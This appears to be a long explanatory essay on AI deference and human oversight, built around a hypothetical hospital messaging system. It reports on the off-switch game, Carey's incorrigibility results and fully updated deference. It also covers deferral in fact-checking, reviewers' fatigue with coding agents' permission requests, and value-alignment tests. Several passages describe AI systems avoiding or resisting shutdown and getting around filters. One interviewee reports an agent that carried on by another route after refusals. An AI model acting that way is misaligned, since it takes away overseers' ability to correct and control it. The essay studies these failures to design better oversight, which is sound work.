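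Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action might help and might also harm. In the hospital example, at 90% confidence, the value of waiting (the left side) is 0.9 and the value of deciding without asking (the right side) is 0. At 99% confidence, they are 0.99 and 0.79. The gap is the value of information before subtracting the burden of asking. It stays above zero while some doubt remains, so even a robot that is nearly certain it is right would still have a reason to leave its off switch working.

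The game has no penalty for taking up the human's attention. With a penalty of 0.5, the aligner at 99% would stop asking about single patients, as before. The result therefore supports leaving people able to intervene more than it supports consulting them constantly.

The value of waiting also depends on the human's choice being informative. If lightning operated the switch, waiting could never beat the better of the robot's other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has the information to choose the right action and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

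Most people are somewhere between the toddler and the perfectly rational human. To model them, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how much more readily the human permits an action as its benefit rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is better if the robot's uncertainty and the human's discernment together outweigh the harm from random corrections. A robot certain of U would wait only for a human who never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only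 five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it less sure than the evidence warranted led it to defer more but achieve less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Mistakes that the aligner does not doubt

All of this assumes that the machine's uncertainty covers the thing it has wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when it doesn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game: a machine learns what a person values from what she does.)

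In Carey's example, a human gives orders and the AI system decides whether to follow them. A safe route is always worth 1 to her. A risky route is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only she knows which. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, so the system counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty system takes the risky route whatever she orders, because that route looks better than the safe one in both cases, so learning more from her doesn't help. The loss of 50 happens 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she would do better not to run the system at all.

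Adding a shutdown button changes nothing if the system decides for itself whether to obey it. Carey then programs the system to always obey the button. The human can now order the safe route and shut the system down if it disobeys, which is worth 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty system will avoid the button if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working system shut itself down. A reward exactly equal to what the system would have received by continuing stops working once avoiding the button brings even a trivial gain.

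A faulty aligner might, for example, count angry replies from patients as a sign of engagement. It would then treat each complaint as evidence that the frank messages were working, and asking patients more often would make it more confident.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether disobedience in an AI system is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argued, or a bug, as Carey argued. People sometimes give bad orders, and a system that has drawn the right conclusions from the evidence does no harm on average when it disobeys. Carey accepts that theorem but points out that it assumes the system is free of the errors a shutdown button is meant to guard against. Milli and colleagues had also proposed a check, in which the system follows orders at first and tests whether its model of the human predicts them. Carey thinks any such check will catch only some kinds of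 error.

Carey's argument is the stronger one for an aligner. Nobody has verified all of its beliefs about what patients value, and the developer would mainly need the override when those beliefs are wrong. Carey recommends relying on one small, verified module rather than on everything the system believes being correct. For the hospital, that module might be a filter, outside the aligner's control, that holds back any message containing survival odds until a doctor releases it. The aligner could still get around the filter by training the assistant to write that "most people in your position don't see another summer".

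Even a sound value-learning system obeys reliably only under certain conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such a system will shut down on request if four conditions hold, including that the human asks for shutdown only when it's needed and that the system knows what she has observed. For example, a doctor may block a message because the patient's daughter has just telephoned, and an aligner that doesn't know about the call could mistake the refusal for an error.

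### What happens when it has nothing left to learn

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, raises a different objection. A machine that defers only because people know something it doesn't will stop deferring once it has learned what they know.

In the article's example, an AI believes that exactly one of three goals is correct. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reaching for the shutdown button, and concludes that the correct goal must be the second or the third. If it can't tell which, it may do best to shut down and leave the matter to the programmers, who know which goal is correct. Even if they are much less capable than the AI, they can get a better result because they will pursue the correct goal, while the AI would have to compromise between two goals.

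But the AI can instead avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is correct, and then pursue that goal with its greater abilities. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything. Designers could try to remove that reason by making the AI believe that watching people would teach it nothing about the correct goal, but it would then also lose its reason to defer, since it would no longer think that people know better.

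Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the article as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. It illustrates the worry with an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it might ask about that conscientiously. Similarly, the hospital's aligner might ask whether patients prefer percentages or words without ever doubting that they want the odds in the first message.

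One reply is that a machine that has correctly learned what people value no longer needs to defer to them, at least not to get information. Deference matters when the machine has become confident of something false, either because its starting assumptions ruled out the truth or because it misread the evidence. That makes the objection essentially the same as Carey's. The Arbital article largely supports this reply. An AI whose starting assumptions reliably led it to the right values would solve the alignment problem, but when the article appeared, nobody had found a way to write such assumptions down.

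A defender of uncertainty could add that an aligner still has a lot to learn, and so plenty to ask about. Even the best simulations of real people predict their answers less accurately than those people's own earlier answers do. This defence is fair for now, but it weakens as prediction improves.

A patient has authority over her own prognosis, so an aligner has a reason to ask her no matter how much it has learned. An aligner that asks only to learn won't act on this reason, because the reason doesn't depend on the aligner's uncertainty. Developers would have to add a separate rule for it.

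### A guarantee against irreparable harm

Most learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything and see what works. A surgical robot can't safely learn that way, because some of its mistakes can't be undone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the assumption and ask whether a system can learn safely if it can consult a mentor.

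In each round, the system sees a new case and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's score is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm, even a single serious medical error. The system never sees these scores, which are multiplied across rounds because one catastrophe ruins the whole attempt. An assistant that is 99.9% safe on each message has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 messages without a catastrophe.

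The system succeeds if, as the number of rounds T grows, its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's and the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero.

This is impossible without some way to carry lessons from one case to another. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which limits how much safety the system can lose by copying what the mentor did in a similar case:

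|safety of the mentor's action here − safety of the mentor's action from the similar case, used here| ≤ L × distance between the cases

L is a constant. If a doctor chose a gentle phone call for one patient, a gentle phone call should be nearly as safe as the doctor's choice for a very similar patient.

Even this isn't enough in general. In the worst case, any system that asks at a rate falling towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor never would. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible cases into many small regions and let the right action in each be independent of the others. The system never asks in most regions, so it has to guess there, and the small risks add up.

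The proof doesn't apply if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough for an ordinary learner to learn, and a fairly simple method then works. The system keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following. Now and then, at random, it asks the mentor what to do and gives less weight to the policies that predicted the wrong answer. When a new case arrives, it uses these weights to pick an action, and takes that action only if the mentor chose it in an earlier case that is similar enough. Otherwise it asks. The learning limits how many mistakes the system makes, and the similarity test limits how bad each one can be.

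Avoiding catastrophe isn't much of an achievement if a system can do it by doing nothing. The system's actions may also change which cases it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to address both problems. It starts with an example called "Heaven or Hell", in which one button leads to high rewards forever, the other leads to low rewards forever, and nothing distinguishes them. No learner can solve this alone, but it can by asking one question of a mentor who knows the answer. The paper proves that its method can bring a system's average reward close to the mentor's while the system asks less and less often, with no resets and no initial knowledge of its surroundings.

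The share of questions falls very slowly, though. Apart from constants, it is at most T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a case. Some rough arithmetic shows how much n matters:

| Dimensions | Share of cases with a question, over a million cases | Increase in cases needed to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 3 | 18% | 256 times |
| 10 | 53% | about 4 million times |

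A frightened patient's situation surely has more than ten relevant dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say that with many dimensions, the rate of questions falls only barely fast enough to count, and they don't consider their algorithm ready for practical use. They expect that starting with a set of past cases, which a hospital has plenty of, would cut the number of questions considerably.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. A palliative care doctor may be safe enough to mentor a system on whether to telephone or write, but it is much less clear that anyone is safe enough to mentor it on what is good for a dying stranger.

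### Noticing that a case is new

The method needs to measure perfectly how similar two cases are. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry about the same cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, though, a good description would have to treat them as very different. They acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar cases reliably is a major open problem.

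*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested how real agents cope with goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned the wrong goal. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent jumped over it and kept running right. The researchers let the agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained with the coin in varied places, and they tried different triggers for asking over 1,000 game levels.

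Asking for help always improved the results. But an agent that asked when it was uncertain about its next move mostly did so after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin. Five measures of uncertainty performed about equally, and all did worse than asking at random. Asking when a detector flagged unusual images or internal states worked about as well as asking at random.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves, which a real developer couldn't do. The controller given the game screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal representation of the screen asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Running right had always been enough in training, and Trinh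 and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably didn't represent the coin at all.

These were small agents in a simple game, and a language model represents far more of what it reads, but the same thing could still happen to an aligner to a lesser degree. If nothing in training depended on whether a patient was alone, her mention that her daughter arrives tomorrow may not make the case look unusual to the aligner, and its confidence won't drop.

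### What should trigger a question

Low confidence is therefore one trigger among several, and each can fail in its own way:

| Reason to ask | Hospital example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The aligner is 70% sure that patients prefer figures to words | It is overconfident |
| High stakes | The message concerns a fatal illness | It underestimates the harm |
| Novelty | No doctor has judged a case like this one | It doesn't register the difference that matters |
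| Irreversibility | A patient can't unread her survival odds | Each step looks reversible, but the whole sequence isn't |
| Wide reuse | The belief will shape every conversation | It treats the belief as a detail of one example |
| Someone's authority | The patient decides when to hear her prognosis | It predicts her consent and doesn't ask |

Higher stakes can make asking the better choice even when confidence doesn't change. If a wrong message did 60 units of harm instead of 20, asking would beat sending at 99% confidence, by 0.49 to 0.39. But an aligner that thinks patients like frankness will probably also think that an unwelcome frank message does little harm. It would then underestimate the stakes for the same reason that it was overconfident.

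People can avoid that problem by deciding in advance which kinds of action the aligner must ask about. They can see that a message mentions death, or that a training set will affect every patient, without knowing what the aligner believes. The hospital could write these rules down and enforce them outside the aligner, much as Carey suggests for shutdown. Low confidence and novelty can't be enforced this way because they depend on the aligner's own view of the case. They are still useful for catching problems nobody thought to write a rule for, as long as the hospital doesn't rely on them for cases it already knows are dangerous.

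Irreversibility deserves particular weight because it prevents the aligner from learning safely by trial and error. The aligner could try a new style of appointment reminder on twenty patients, see how they respond and change it back. With a new way of communicating a terminal prognosis, a mistake would harm the first twenty patients before anyone could correct it. The developer can retrain the assistant afterwards, but that won't help patients who have already read the message.

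Asking can itself be irreversible, because a question can reveal information. If a hospital's assistant asks "Would you like to see your full results now?" only when the results are bad, patients will soon learn that the question means bad news. To avoid this, the hospital would have to ask everyone, preferably before the scan.

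## Does sending only the doubtful cases to people work?

An aligner's low confidence shouldn't be its only reason for involving a person, but it is the easiest one to automate. An AI judges every case, and people see only the ones it is unsure about. Researchers call this deferral. It helps only if the AI is less accurate when it is less confident, and people do better than the AI on the cases they receive.

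*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether both conditions hold. This is the fact-checking work that Bridgers and her colleagues at Google DeepMind defended in their exchange with Charlie Steiner.

### Fact-checking 1,918 sentences

The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters checked each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

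The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. It rated each sentence 50 times. The researchers discarded attempts in the wrong format and took the most common verdict among the rest. The AI's confidence was the share of those remaining attempts that agreed with the verdict, so if 30 out of 40 usable attempts came out as "accurate", its confidence was 0.75. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

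The researchers also recruited 475 people online to rate the same sentences without AI help. Each sentence got five or six ratings. Under deferral, the AI's verdict stood if its confidence was above 0.62. Otherwise, the majority vote of the human raters replaced it.

| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with doubtful cases deferred to people | 89.3% |
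| AI, with doubtful cases deferred to people who saw its evidence | 91.3% |

(An appendix gives the majority vote as 84.7%, which is still below the AI.)

It may seem odd that adding the less accurate judge improved the result. The explanation is that the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on only 280 sentences, about one in seven. On those the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time:

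280 × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 30 more correct verdicts

30 ÷ 1,918 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Adding 1.6 points to the AI's 87.7% gives 89.3%.

The same figures show that the AI made about 236 errors, of which only about 111 were among the 280 deferred sentences. The other 125 or so never reached a person, so overall accuracy would have been about 93.5% even if people had judged every deferred sentence perfectly. Deferring many more sentences wouldn't have helped, because deferral did no better than the AI alone once the threshold reached about 0.74.

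The gain may also be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 for giving some of the best results on these sentences and did not test it on a separate set.

### What to show the person who checks

People tend to follow a machine's recommendation even when their own judgement would have been better, which psychologists call automation bias. A doctor who receives a doubtful case might want to know the AI's opinion, but knowing it could bias the doctor's own. Jain and colleagues use the term over-reliance for when someone does worse with an AI's help than without it on cases the AI got wrong.

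To measure it, they divided a new round of participants into ten groups. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's work. The most informative comparison is between three of the groups, on the 280 doubtful sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
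| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is not in the paper but follows from its other figures.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right but so badly when it was wrong that they were not reliably better overall than people working alone. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even though the score was low for all of these sentences and the instructions warned that the verdict could be wrong. Showing the verdict alone had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Showing two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, neither misled nor helped people.

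Search results and quotations were the only form of help that improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. The quotations were word for word from web pages, so they could be useful even if the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. On these 280 sentences the AI was good at finding material but poor at judging it, and this form of help gave raters the material and left them to judge what it implied.

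Participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them when Jain and colleagues offered some participants double pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The offer did help participants working alone, who scored 67.1% on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, up from 61.4%.

Practice mattered more. By a third round, many participants had done the task before, and individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The quoted evidence no longer made a reliable difference, and showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Deferring to practised raters gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with evidence. The 91.3% in the first table came from a run open to previous participants, so practice probably accounts for some of that gain too, as the researchers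 acknowledge.

This suggests that the hospital should give a doctor the patient's message, the relevant notes and any research the AI has found, but not the AI's recommendation. It also suggests testing this again after a few months, since help that is good for new reviewers may hold them back once they have experience.

### What the experiment can't tell the hospital

The experiment needed a correct answer for each sentence, and three trained people could supply one by looking up facts, such as whether strawberries contain vitamin C, that don't depend on who is asking. There is no reference to consult on whether a frightened patient is better off reading her survival odds tonight. Jain and colleagues mention moral reasoning as an area where there may be no good way to get reliable labels. Without labels, a developer can't calculate how often the AI is right when it is 90% confident, or show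 that doctors do better than the AI on the cases it defers.

The study measured confidence by how well 50 attempts agreed. This reveals a belief that the AI holds weakly, because the attempts differ. But a mistake that the AI doesn't doubt, like the sign error in Carey's example, can produce 50 matching attempts, so no doctor sees the case. The 125 unseen errors in the fact-checking study show that such mistakes go unreviewed even when confidence is fairly well calibrated overall.

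To find such errors, people have to check some of the cases the AI is sure about. This is a different job from judging the doubtful ones, because errors are much rarer. The AI was wrong on about two in five of the 280 doubtful sentences, but only about one in thirteen of the other 1,638. A better AI would make errors rarer still, and people are bad at finding rare things.

### Looking for something rare

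Researchers have studied this mostly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in a scan. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often the target appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

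It also occurs among experts doing their own jobs. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case while reading it. They missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but as Evans and her colleagues point out, one would expect radiologists to try harder with what they believe are real patients.

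The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People remain about as able to tell a target from a harmless item, but they demand more evidence before they report one. This shift was no smaller in professionals than in novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the pooled estimate may be too high.

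Feedback after every case made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people come to expect nothing when almost all the feedback confirms that nothing was there. A doctor who approves messages all week and hears each time that the patient was fine could shift in the same way.

Reading a message is a different task from scanning an image, and a doctor may notice a cruel sentence more easily than a faint shadow on an X-ray. The closest evidence on how people review an AI's proposed actions comes from coding agents' permission requests.

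### Clicking "approve"

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code write software and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask permission before acting. This can lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue."

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore had an outside firm run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after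 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943. People added almost nothing here, unlike in the fact-checking study, where they were valuable because they got many of the AI's hard cases right.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated reviewer the default, so some caution is warranted. The testers worked in a mock environment with none of their own files at risk, and people protecting their own company's data might be more careful. But independent research also finds weak review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with human review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set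 the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information for a sensible decision (some reports involved both). Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. One said that after several refusals, the agent carried on by another route.

Part of the problem is how the requests are written. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of them show only the raw command on a single line. The user can't tell from this what the command will do to her files. A doctor would have a similar problem if the hospital's aligner asked her to approve "update tone examples, batch 14".

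One response is to let a second AI review everything, as Anthropic now does by default for many users. A second AI seems better than a tired person at reviewing dangerous commands. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated reviewers missed some cases where agents exceeded their permissions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. A second AI may also share the aligner's mistaken belief about frankness and so approve the same cruel message.

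### Making occasional checks worth having

The hospital therefore still needs people to check some of the aligner's work, and it can arrange the checks to make them more likely to catch mistakes.

**People could make their own judgement before seeing the AI's.** The doctor would record her decision, then see what the aligner recommends and explain any disagreement. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including one by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. They did not test this themselves, but their results on verdicts and evidence suggest the same. But this takes longer because the doctor has to do the full task instead of glancing at an answer.

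Combining independent judgements also improves accuracy. In the run that gave 91.3%, individual raters were right about 75% of the time on the doubtful sentences, and their majority vote about 85% of the time. If the hospital can afford three doctors for a difficult case, they should decide separately before they talk to each other. The evidence that a second reader helps with rare targets is less consistent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second reader helped and another in which it didn't.

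A hospital can plant cases with known answers to measure how many bad messages its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from approval rates. Airports in many countries already do this by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage, and screeners who miss too many have to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggest that their method could become a routine way to audit radiologists.

Planted cases can also make reviewers better, depending on how many there are and what they look like. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, volunteers searched for a rare T or a rare O among similar letters. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary cases and pointed out each planted target after the volunteer had responded. In those blocks, volunteers found more of the rare targets in the ordinary cases, with hardly any false alarms. But if all the planted targets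 were Ts, people got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled the commonly planted letter, rather than searching more items overall.

A hospital that planted messages with explicit survival odds could therefore train its doctors to notice numbers and overlook the sentence about not seeing another summer. The hospital would need to plant many kinds of cases, but it could plant only mistakes that someone had already thought of. It would also need a large number of planted cases, and adding 50 for every 150 real ones increases the reviewers' workload by a third. Evans and colleagues added far fewer, which was enough to measure performance but probably not to change it.

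Earlier results are also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one worked. It inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Rewards may help if they favour the rare target. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones. That may be why the flat bonus in the fact-checking study achieved so little, though the tasks were very different.

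**Sessions should be short, and the work should rotate.** The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is the most direct evidence for this. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most missed rare targets to wandering attention, which is another reason to expect breaks to help. But neither study tested rotation. Rotation could lower accuracy if it meant constantly bringing in new reviewers, because the fact-checkers became much more accurate with practice. It would be safer to keep the same doctors and alternate reviewing with their other work.

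**Systems should ask fewer, larger questions.** Claude Code's users reject only 3% of its requests to run a command, but 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans are easier to understand and contain more to disagree with, so attention doesn't explain the whole difference, but it still suggests that people engage when the decision is recognisably theirs. Developers can cut the number of small requests by confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where its mistakes do limited damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that this reduced Claude Code's requests by 84%. The hospital's aligner could likewise experiment freely on simulated patients, then ask the head of palliative care only whether the assistant should give survival odds before a patient asks for them.

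**Reviewers should also see some cases the aligner is sure about.** They will never find a confident mistake if they see only doubtful cases, but they would rarely find any mistakes among confident cases alone. The hospital could put both kinds in one queue without marking which is which. If the queue held equal numbers of each, the error rates in the fact-checking study suggest that the aligner would be wrong in nearly one case in four, often enough to keep reviewers looking. Jain and colleagues did not try this, and a random sample would still miss most confident mistakes. But if doctors kept rejecting messages the aligner had been certain about, the hospital would know that the aligner's confidence was a poor guide to when it should ask a person.

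## How many questions would show that an aligner has understood?

A mixed queue lets doctors catch some of the aligner's confident mistakes, but the hospital still has to decide how many cases they should check before it trusts the aligner. The number depends on how much one answer reveals about the others. A driving examiner can pass a learner after less than an hour because someone who gives way correctly at four junctions will probably do so at the fifth. If the learner's behaviour at one junction revealed nothing about how she would behave at the next, the examiner would have to watch her at hundreds of junctions.

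In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tried to design a "driver's test" for a machine's values. They wanted a test with few questions that any robot could take but only an aligned one would pass.

### A driver's test for values

Their robot moves between situations, called states, and the human's values give each state a reward. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. A robot is ε-value aligned if, wherever it starts, the human loses at most ε by letting it act:

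V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

Here V*(s) is the most the human could get from state s, judged by her own values, and V^π(s) is what the robot's policy π gets her. The definition depends only on behaviour, so a robot with different values counts as aligned if those values lead to equally good choices. It also covers every state, so a robot that does well on average but terribly in one rare situation isn't aligned.

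Brown and colleagues then look for the smallest test that a misaligned robot passes with probability at most δ_fpr and an aligned one fails with probability at most δ_fnr. A hospital would worry more about a false pass, which harms patients, than about a false failure, which only wastes a good assistant.

To get by with few questions, they assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest value according to its own rewards. They also assume that its rewards and the human's are weighted sums of the same features. Everything the robot values is then contained in its list of weights, w′. Take a state s, the action a that the human considers best there, and a worse action b. The robot agrees with her about these two actions if

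w′ · (Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0

Φ(s,a) lists how much of each feature would follow from taking action a and then continuing as the human would want. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding up the results. Each inequality rules out some possible weights, and the weights that satisfy all of them form a flat-sided region called the aligned reward polytope. Brown and colleagues prove that any rational robot whose weights lie inside it is exactly aligned, with ε = 0. The inequalities use ">" because a robot whose weights were all zero would satisfy every inequality with "≥" but might do anything, since it would value every outcome equally.

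Many of the inequalities follow from others, and a standard calculation removes the redundant ones. In one example, a robot on an island has to reach a green goal without walking into the water. The human's weights are 50 for green, −1 for each white square of land and −50 for each blue square of water. Every square adds inequalities, but two questions cover them all. The first is whether the robot would rather go to the goal or visit more white squares, and the second is whether it would rather cross white squares or blue ones.

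Suppose the first question compares a step onto green with three more steps on white, and the second compares one white square with one blue square. If later rewards count in full, the right answers mean:

green weight > 3 × white weight

white weight > blue weight

The human's weights pass, since 50 > −3 and −1 > −50. A robot with weights of 100, −2 and −100 also passes and would behave in exactly the same way. A robot that doesn't mind water, with weights of 50, −1 and 0, gets the second question wrong. The robot with no preferences gets both wrong.

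The number of questions the tester needs also depends on what the robot can answer. If it can report its weights, one question is enough. If the tester can only watch it act, no finite number of observations can prove exact alignment, because a robot acting at random might happen to choose correctly every time.

### Six questions about driving

On the island, the human could write her values down as numbers. For people who can't, Brown and colleagues had a program infer the weights by showing a simulated person pairs of routes for a car near another vehicle and asking which was better. The program discarded pairs that were nearly tied, since an acceptable robot could reasonably answer those differently from the person. It also removed redundant questions and used the rest as the test.

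The best of these tests sorted every sampled set of robot values correctly into aligned and misaligned. One had only six questions, but the program had chosen those six from 100 that the simulated person had answered. Accuracy improved little after about 50 answers. Most of the work therefore goes into building the test, which can then be used on any number of robots.

A pilot with real people's preferences reached at most 72% accuracy. About half of the robots counted as aligned, so guessing would have scored around 50%. The pilot is weak evidence either way, because the researchers supplied the preferences themselves and had no independent way of knowing which robots were aligned. They looked at one route that each robot's values produced and called the robot aligned if the route looked reasonable. They describe this procedure as "unjustified", since values that produce a sensible ordinary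 drive may be badly wrong in situations the drive never reaches.

### Two questions from a very powerful tester

Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can verify ε-alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and rewards. The tester must be able to build any environment she likes, and the robot must answer each "question" with its entire policy for one of them.

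She rates every state from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In each test environment, the robot can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst. Suppose she rates some state 0.7 and will tolerate an error of 0.05. In the first environment, the gamble from that state offers a 65% chance of the best state, and the robot should stay. In the second, it offers 75%, and the robot should gamble. If the robot does both, its own rating of the state must lie between 0.65 and 0.75. The same two environments test every other state in this way.

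For a hospital that distinguished a million patient situations, the two questions would contain about two million choices, and someone would have to rate every situation first. Still, the theorem shows why verifying values can take fewer questions than learning them. A tester who already knows the right answers needs only two, while an earlier method for discovering an unknown robot's rewards needs more as the number of states or the required precision grows.

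### Do language models meet the assumptions?

The shortest test is to ask the robot how much weight it gives each outcome. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, checked whether language models can answer such a question. They gave models medical cases and asked how likely the patient was to have a certain condition. Separately, they asked the models whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. From these answers they inferred the weights on a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's choices. They also asked the models what weights they would use.

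| Model | Decisions that fit its stated costs | Decisions that fit the costs inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

So the one-question test would have given a false picture of all four. They are also only roughly rational, since even the best-fitting costs left 18% to 39% of their decisions unexplained.

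The models became much more consistent (85% to 100%) when the prompt included a probability of disease, but this also changed the costs their choices implied, and they deferred less. A test that relies on fixed weights can't account for this change, because passing it with one wording wouldn't show what the model would do with another. These models are no longer the newest, and the high scores suggest that better ones could come closer to the rational robot. The hospital would have to measure how close its own aligner comes.

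The assumption of shared features is harder to check. Suppose the island robot also likes red squares, and neither question includes any. It would pass the test and then walk into the sea to reach a red square. An aligner could similarly give weight to how quickly a conversation ends, which no question about frankness would reveal. Brown and colleagues reply that neural networks can learn complex features and that some robots can notice when their features don't explain what a person wants, but this helps only if the robot does notice.

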